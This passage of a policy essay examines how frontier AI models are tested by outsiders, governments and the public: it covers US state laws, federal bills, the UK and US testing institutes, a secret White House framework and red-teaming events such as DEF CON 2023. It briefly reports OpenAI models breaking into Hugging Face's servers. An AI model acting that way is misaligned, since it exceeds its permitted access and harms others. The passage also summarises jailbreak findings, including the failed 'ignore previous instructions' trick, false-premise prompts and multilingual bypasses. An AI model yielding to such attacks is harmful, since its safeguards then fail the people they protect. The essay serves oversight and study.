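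The company must publish the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, provided that it describes and justifies what it removes. But DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. An official who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing paragraph by calling it a trade secret may therefore have to go to court to find out.

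A more basic limit is that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, and the Act mostly requires a company to follow a framework it wrote itself. Each framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks, but the Act sets no minimum. Suppose one developer promises five outside red-teaming exercises a year and manages four, while another promises none. The first developer's auditor has a deviation to explain, while the second developer may get a clean report. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise as little as it reasonably can.

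| Law | Must outsiders test or audit? | What the public can read | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | Outsiders test models of companies that signed the Code, with two exceptions | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | No | Framework, and a report on each model stating how far outsiders took part | $1 million per violation |
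| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028, but no required testing of models | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Would the fines change a company's mind?

The invented firm that was weighing an outside test stood to lose $35 million by testing while its rivals went ahead. Now suppose a law requires the test and sets a $1 million fine for skipping it. If the firm thinks only about money and expects its rivals to ignore the law, it will pay the fine and save $34 million. With a $3 million fine, it would still save $32 million.

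Now suppose the fine is 3% of turnover and the firm sells $20 billion of services a year. The fine could reach $600 million, so the firm should test if it sees more than about a 6% chance of paying the full amount.

This arithmetic understates the law's effect, because a law also changes what rivals do. If they all obey it, the test pays for itself, as it did under a joint promise, and the fine mainly serves to make that promise believable. But the deeper investigation would leave the firm $5 million worse off even if everybody waited. Only an expected penalty of more than $5 million would offset that loss, and no American state can impose one that large for a single violation.

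Companies also obey laws for reasons other than fines. A listed company that breaks a safety law may have to explain itself to shareholders, and a government may stop buying from it. A million-dollar penalty that comes with a public finding could therefore hurt a company much more than the fine alone. Still, it seems risky to rely on embarrassment to enforce a law, since voluntary promises already depend on it.

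### Congress after the Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a binding alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

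The bill would give a government board 45 days of access, which the developer could not refuse. That is longer than the few weeks outside testers have usually had, but independent evaluators would benefit only if the board brought them in.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Cruz said he shared the worries about safety but complained that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, spoke of the race with China, and opposed legislating hastily. Some of this is a real disagreement about who should have the power to restrict a model. A board that can do so on its own judgement could also favour a friendly company or punish a critic.

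Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Senators had earlier discussed a legal "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Those bipartisan talks had stalled by the morning of Warner's request (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

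The November elections improved the prospects for a law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and some Republicans also want binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri has called for mandatory testing before release, and a fellow Republican, Nathaniel Moran, is helping to found a House caucus on AI safety. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Amodei has said the coming months will be "an intense time for AI legislation".

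None of this has produced a federal mandate yet. Bills that Congress does not pass before the current session ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Asked in September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Guardrails are popular partly because the word is vague. A senator could satisfy most of that 91% with a bill that required companies to publish a safety plan.

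### Private verifiers with a state licence

Governments have trouble hiring people who can test a frontier model, and developers don't want officials deciding which models they may sell. One proposed compromise is for private organisations to do the checking under a government licence. *Regulatory Markets* (Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, 2023) describes a version of this. The government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose standards fell.

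SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have rewarded companies for getting their models certified instead of requiring it. The state would have approved private bodies to certify models, and a developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in later lawsuits over harm its model caused. A developer facing unpredictable lawsuits might value that protection highly. But it would put the people suing at a disadvantage, and if it were too generous, the public would lose too, because fear of lawsuits is one reason for a company to keep looking for flaws after certification.

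The most developed federal proposal would be compulsory for the biggest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes how it would work. A new official in the Commerce Department would license "independent verification organisations". Developers with revenue above $5 billion that had also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the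 model. Developers in the next size tier would need only a yearly compliance audit.

This would go well beyond Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own plan. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. Developers that broke these rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum fine for a single violation, the invented firm would lose its $35 million saving in 35 days.

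Companies would gain something too, enough to make this quite a good deal for any that fear an abrupt ban more than a slow inspection. States could no longer impose their own new requirements for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order, not through improvised measures such as export controls. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made fresh findings, and the company could challenge it in court.

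The bill's weak point is its standard for acceptable mitigation, which is enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard, and a company would have a strong incentive to hire the more lenient one. The bill would require a federal watchdog to report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees company accountants, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. The public also seems likely to see little of the results, because the office's summary includes a duty to publish the redacted compliance audit but none to publish the verifier's assessment.

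### What opponents say, and the replies

Opponents worry first about small companies. A large developer can spread the cost of auditors and lawyers over billions in sales, while a start-up might have to give up an engineer to pay for them. Legislators have largely accepted this argument. California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting, and Illinois requires smaller developers of frontier models to publish basic information and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an audit. The problem with exempting these developers is that low revenue doesn't make their models less dangerous. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by also counting a developer's spending, but a company would still need revenue above $50 million to reach the tier that requires an audit.

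Some critics also suspect that large companies welcome rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation in June 2026. The size thresholds are a good answer to this suspicion, because the heaviest duties fall on the large companies. But the thresholds don't stop those companies from shaping the rules to be easy for them, which is what worries Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman who complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. The history of SB 53 gives him some support, since legislators cut the provisions on testers' access and audits while trying to satisfy opponents, who included several technology trade groups.

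When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A legislature can allow for this by requiring competent outside testing without choosing the attacks, as European financial regulators do when they make banks undergo simulated hacking. A statute that listed particular jailbreaks to try would be useless within months, but none of the laws described here fixes a list of tests.

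The laws do risk falling behind in how they decide who must comply. All three state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so they would miss an equally dangerous model trained with less computing. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but, according to the summary, not lower them. Warner took a better approach in the Secure AI Act, a separate bill in July. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill defined a frontier model by what the model can do. This definition is difficult to apply, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the testing requirement covers it.

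The most serious objection to relying on law is probably that audits turn into box-ticking. Once a report is required by law, companies learn how to produce one, and auditors who want to be hired again learn what a passing report looks like. Brundage and colleagues support audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". The usual reply is that even a dull inspection forces a company to keep records and makes lying riskier. That is true and a good reason to have audits, but it doesn't get anyone to attack the model. A legislature that wants red-teaming has to require it specifically, with rules on how long testers get, what they can see and what they may publish. The European Code includes some of these rules, but the American state laws don't.

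The last objection is that state laws conflict, and a developer that sells one model across the country can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. So far the conflict is small. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same template, and Illinois will let a company comply by following federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois adds an audit requirement, but a company can meet it without breaking any California rule.

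The more important question is what would replace the state laws if Congress overrode them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed writing the state rules into federal law and barring states from adopting different ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines that plan. A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, Roll Call (2026) reported, while adding licensed verifiers at the federal level. Even that draft drew industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

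Supporters of mandatory testing could reasonably accept a federal override of state law that came with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, because they would be trading a yearly audit of paperwork for continuous access. They would have much more reason to be wary of an override that came with disclosure rules alone. The Illinois audit does not start until January 2028, so Congress could abolish the only American duty to admit an outside auditor before any company has had to comply.

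## The view that governments should do the testing, and what moves them

Even under the Illinois law, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. A government laboratory doesn't need the developer's fee, so it has no contract to lose by writing a harsh report.

State testers can also work with secrets. In the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is generally secret by law from the moment anyone produces it, so a company's ordinary staff can't lawfully learn enough to judge which of a chatbot's answers would help a bomb-maker. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American warhead stockpile. The agency's specialists red-teamed Claude and gave the company a list of warning signs it could use without seeing the secrets behind them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a filter based on this work had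 separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

A state can also pass a law that makes a company hand over a model. The European Commission can already require this, but the best-known government testers, in London and Washington, cannot.

### Two institutes that need permission

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

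The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers set it up without a statute, so it tests unreleased models only when developers agree to give it access. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, some of whom had previously worked for the companies whose models they tested.

The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI was recently seeking 3,000 times the US centre's budget from private investors.

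The US centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
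|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, working through agreements |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A "tiny" division with an acting director |
| Pre-release access | Developers grant it voluntarily | Developers grant it voluntarily; the centre also has a role in the White House's 2026 framework |
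| What it publishes | Research, testing software and some results on named models | Stopped publishing its model reviews in 2026 |
| Can a company refuse? | Yes | Yes on paper, but refusing may be costly |

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published results from their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including which dangers they had looked for and how the models compared with older ones. But in June 2026 administration officials told the US centre to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and ABC News reported in November that the centre was still not publishing.

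Free testing doesn't remove a company's main reason to refuse it. The invented firm in the earlier example would save the $5 million price of the test, but testing alone would still cost it $80 million in delay and bad publicity and bring it only $50 million in benefits.

### How a voluntary scheme became hard to refuse

Sixteen months after President Trump revoked the Biden order on sharing test results, his administration was planning something that Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, called "remarkably similar, and arguably more intrusive". The situation had changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at hacking.

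The White House prepared an executive order in late May and invited AI executives, then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30.

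The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to write a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials would also design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

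Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market anyway. On 12 June it applied export controls, which normally restrict what may go abroad without a licence, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the Fable 5 measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the new rules, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended public access to both models worldwide. It also says that nobody had previously used this legal authority to control access to an AI model.

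Some government-approved trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models were available again the next day.

By then OpenAI had changed its own plans. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Sam Altman told users this was "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls now serve as an implicit threat to every developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning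 Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion.

The invented firm illustrates how such a threat works. Even with a free test, going first would leave the firm $30 million worse off, so it would normally refuse. But suppose refusing brings a 10% chance of a suspension that would cost $400 million, and accepting removes that risk. The expected loss from refusing is then $40 million, which is more than the $30 million loss from accepting, so the firm accepts even if officials never mention a penalty.

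The threat might not survive a lawsuit. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a company has to weigh its chance of winning in court against losing weeks of sales and angering the federal government, which is also a customer, so an unlawful threat can work for a long time if no company wants to challenge it.

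This gives some support to the view that governments can get access that companies would otherwise refuse. But it is a poor template for testing, because Commerce could restrict a model's distribution without using competent testers, following a set method or explaining its decision publicly. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico that there had been "no hiring of experts" and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

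### Seven pages that nobody outside may read

Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. On 4 August, they went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the White House would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported.

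Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible. Testers can learn more from a late version about what customers will get, but the developer then has less time to fix serious problems before launch.

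Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority, the trusted partners, and the terms of a related clearing house for software flaws. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government said in a letter of 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding them all. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 were messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners.

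The letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and one of the exemptions the government now cites for the framework applies only to classified information. Both are hard to reconcile with what a White House official reportedly said in August: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them". Either officials classified the framework later or the August remark was wrong.

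The secrecy may even work against the government's aims. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed three questions as unanswered: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British institute, which could lose early access to American models because of a rule it has not seen.

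### What officials gain and lose by testing

National security concerns most reliably get officials to act, but they also narrow what officials test. The benchmark in Trump's order is about hacking. When Britain renamed its institute, the government announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

Rivalry with China can push officials towards testing or away from it. In September 2025 the US centre published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, so the centre could test them without permission, and the results suited the administration politically. When the models are American, the same rivalry gives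 officials a reason to avoid delaying releases. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

Officials fear being blamed for slowing the industry, and the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that companies know how to use that fear. The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's staff attended the August meetings and that its head, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. That doesn't prove he obtained the exemption. The government can't recall open models after release, which is a practical reason to leave them out at that stage but makes testing before release more important. The day after the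 Axios report, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

Governments also depend on the companies for knowledge. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials finished it. Consulting them is sensible when they know things officials don't, but it also lets them influence the test they will face. A government with few experts can't easily tell a good technical objection from a self-serving one. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments having the expertise and speed to do the job. OpenAI has asked for the US centre to get more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer prefers a competent tester to an unpredictable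 one.

Either a new president or the current one can change policy quickly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the June order has the structure of a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. Even a statute wouldn't by itself protect testers from political pressure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Critics worried that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Both could easily happen, because working closer to the president would give the centre more of his attention but also more to lose if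 it displeased him.

Embarrassment matters most when the system belongs to the government. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to pick out suspicious claims for advance benefit payments. In February 2024, its own analysis found that the system treated people differently by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this months later through a legal charity's freedom of information request. Fear of a scandal had given the department a reason to test the system, but also a reason not to publicise what it found.

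### Governments as customers

A government can require tests as a condition of buying AI without passing a new law, but it seldom uses this power to demand outside red-teaming. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The term covers systems whose output largely decides things such as a person's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had a year to comply, and their own AI chiefs could grant waivers. An agency that couldn't see inside a supplier's model could satisfy the rule by testing it with black-box access.

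These rules have an advantage over tests of a bare model because they require the agency to consider how it will use the product. A chatbot that summarises news well may still invent a symptom when it summarises a patient's file. But the same agency chooses the system, tests it and decides whether the result is good enough, much as a developer does when it tests its own model.

The US government has been more demanding about politics. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and the budget office followed with contract rules that December. The Defense Department has also been fighting in court to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over its contract. Buyers can put pressure on developers, but they use that pressure for whatever they care about at the time.

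Governments have less financial leverage over AI companies than one might expect. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for a dollar, which suggests that they valued the government's prestige and future business more than its immediate payments. A threat to cancel a one-dollar contract is weak unless other customers would follow the government's lead. Some might, particularly hospitals and banks that lack their own testers.

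The Pentagon, which had already paid outsiders to attack its websites, has gone further than most buyers by asking the people who would use a product to attack it. In early 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran a public contest to find bias in a chatbot, with $24,000 in prizes. It then worked with the non-profit Humane Intelligence on a larger exercise in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

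This is useful evidence that a government can organise such testing at a reasonable scale, and doctors are likely to notice errors that a weapons specialist would miss. The count of 800 is harder to interpret, because two people may have reported the same fault and some faults are more serious than others. Omitting an allergy from a note, for example, is worse than omitting a comma. The Pentagon's announcement in January 2025 gave the totals and promised to use the findings in new tests and policies. It did not name the models or list what the testers had found, so a civilian hospital choosing among the same three products would have learned only that all of them needed checking.

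### What is known about China

China requires more checks before release than the United States does, at least for products the public will use. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before launching a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard sets out how to do the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside body.

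The state also does some testing itself. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, have tested companies' models with questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The standard's list of dangers puts content that threatens the political order first, and also includes discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights.

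In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed voluntary safety commitments that included red-teaming, through an industry alliance. Chinese laboratories also publish research on whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Outsiders know much less about whether independent testers get access to unreleased models, how much they can see, or whether a bad result has ever stopped a launch.

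China's case therefore shows why compulsory state testing shouldn't be equated with testing in the public interest. A regulator that can block any product may still use that power mainly to protect the government from criticism. American officials who cite China as a reason to avoid delay should also remember that Chinese companies face pre-release checks too. The two countries may have some room to cooperate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that there was an opening for safety talks with Beijing, Curi reported.

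### Whom secret testing protects

Sceptics object that a state which tests in secret mostly protects itself. It can learn of a new hacking tool early and secure its own computers while everyone else waits. The objection applies to the NSA, which decides which models count as dangerous under the June order, because it both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds software flaws endangers the networks the agency defends but also greatly helps it break into others.

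This worry has a precedent. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying for more than five years, and told the company only after somebody stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it when criminals used the stolen tool two months later. The attack, WannaCry, disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, so patients in another country were among those harmed by the NSA's secrecy.

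The usual reply is that some findings are dangerous to publish. A prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous until the developer blocks it, and perhaps afterwards if it also works on other models. Test questions have to stay secret too, because a developer that has them can train a model to pass without making it safer. Companies may also refuse to give an institute access to their models if it can't keep their trade secrets.

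This is a good reason to withhold the attack, the questions and the trade secrets, but not to hide which models the government tested, for how long, with what access, or whether the developer fixed the serious problems. The joint reports of 2024 gave scores for tests on biology and hacking without publishing the dangerous material. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

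The US government has published the rules for a secret process before. In November 2017, after the WannaCry cyberattack, the White House released a charter explaining how agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. The charter names the agencies that take part and the factors they weigh, without identifying any flaws. Officials could publish the same information for the AI framework, along with the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without those criteria, as the Center for American Progress points out, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other without anyone outside knowing.

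Events of the same summer also undermine the claim that security requires everyone to stay silent. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Protect Democracy cites these reports as the kind of disclosure that lets others learn from a failure, and complains that outside researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same problem. A court could still order officials to release the seven-page framework, but the group warned in September that several more rounds of models would go through the review before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

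## The view that users and affected groups should do the testing

People who want users and affected groups to do the testing object to letting any small group decide which dangers to look for, whether its members work for a ministry, a developer or an audit firm. Even if the White House published its testing framework, officials would still make that decision. Experts look for harms they can imagine, and few have had a chatbot misread their dialect or misstate the rules for a benefit they depend on.

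Public red-teaming events since 2023 are good evidence that ordinary people find flaws quickly, including some that specialists weren't looking for. But the public has had very little say over what happens to the findings.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Two non-profits, the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, made the fullest case for this view in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. For it, Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. The exercises they followed included one at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, a project in which local election officials tested chatbots, and an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. One interviewee, who had helped to organise a public contest, said that safety has to be defined "continuously by a broad range of people".

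The researchers found that practitioners often disagreed about how a model should behave. They cite Google's image generator, which in February 2024 drew multiracial soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had been adding terms about diversity to users' requests without telling them, partly so that the model wouldn't draw every chief executive as a white man. Engineers could stop it from drawing the soldiers, but no test could determine what a typical chief executive ought to look like. A company that settles that question alone makes a political choice for everyone who uses the product.

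Singh and colleagues mainly object that the public gets to test only finished systems. By the time volunteers can test a system, the developer has already chosen the training data and the product's purpose. Singh and colleagues want people to have a say earlier, and they want red-teamers to examine the company that builds a model and the society that uses it, as well as the model's answers.

The Alliance had helped to host the DEF CON event, and the interviewees were mostly people already involved in red-teaming, so *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* is better evidence of what worries insiders than of whether the public finds more flaws than experts do. But it has some support from separate research. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate the sets of hostile prompts that developers use for testing. It concludes that their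 idea of risk leads them to overlook who is using a model and in what context.

### DEF CON, 2023

The event that made public red-teaming famous took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the companies whose models people could attack: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. DEF CON's AI Village, the non-profit SeedAI, and Humane Intelligence organised the event. Humane Intelligence later worked on the Pentagon's medical exercise.

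Participants picked from 21 tasks on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They could earn 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group, KQED reported. Other tasks included extracting a hidden credit card number and getting a model to invent an American law. The organisers based the list on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so participants did not decide which harms it covered.

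The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 attempts that they thought had succeeded, and judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%. The rate varied widely between tasks, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic, 61% for made-up geography and 45% for false statements about the law. They accepted only 24% for getting a chatbot to call one group of people less valuable than another and 20% for getting it to excuse human rights abuses. These are shares of the attempts people chose to submit, so they don't measure how often the chatbots made each kind of error.

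The most useful finding was that asking a chatbot a question with a false premise worked much better than telling it to ignore its previous instructions, a trick well known to hackers that failed all 580 times. One participant asked how Qatar's position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy. Qatar isn't a significant producer, but the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence at the time, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' false beliefs.

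This is good evidence for involving the public, because ordinary users constantly make this kind of mistake without meaning to attack anything. A professional focused on inventing clever attacks could easily overlook it.

It is much harder to say what the companies did with the results. The organisers released the conversations as a "semi-public" dataset and suggested that vendors use it to measure, for example, how often a model refuses a request. But they did not label the conversations by vendor, according to their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). An outsider who read about the Qatari iron could not tell which company's model had made it up, or check a year later whether that company had fixed the problem.

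### The American pilot whose report never appeared

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the US testing centre, tried a version with a qualifying round, working with Humane Intelligence. Any adult living in the United States could enter the online round that autumn, and 457 people enrolled, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by several people involved in the exercise. Participants tried to get three language models to give away the plots of television shows, suggest harmful food or invent travel information.

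NIST (2025) used each of these trivial-sounding tasks as a stand-in for a more serious failure. A model that gives away the end of a series might also give away private or dangerous information, and one that puts nuts in a recipe for someone with an allergy may also fail to adapt to users in other ways. Participants scored by producing as many forbidden outputs as they could, and the organisers drew the second-round team from the 30 highest scorers.

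That round took place in October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), Humane Intelligence had invited companies to donate access to workplace products. Four companies took part. The organisers split the testers into two teams, which looked for six kinds of risk and judged how useful NIST's list of AI risks was as a guide.

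The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards in two days. Meta's Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other products revealed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use, which NIST should know because it wants companies to adopt them.

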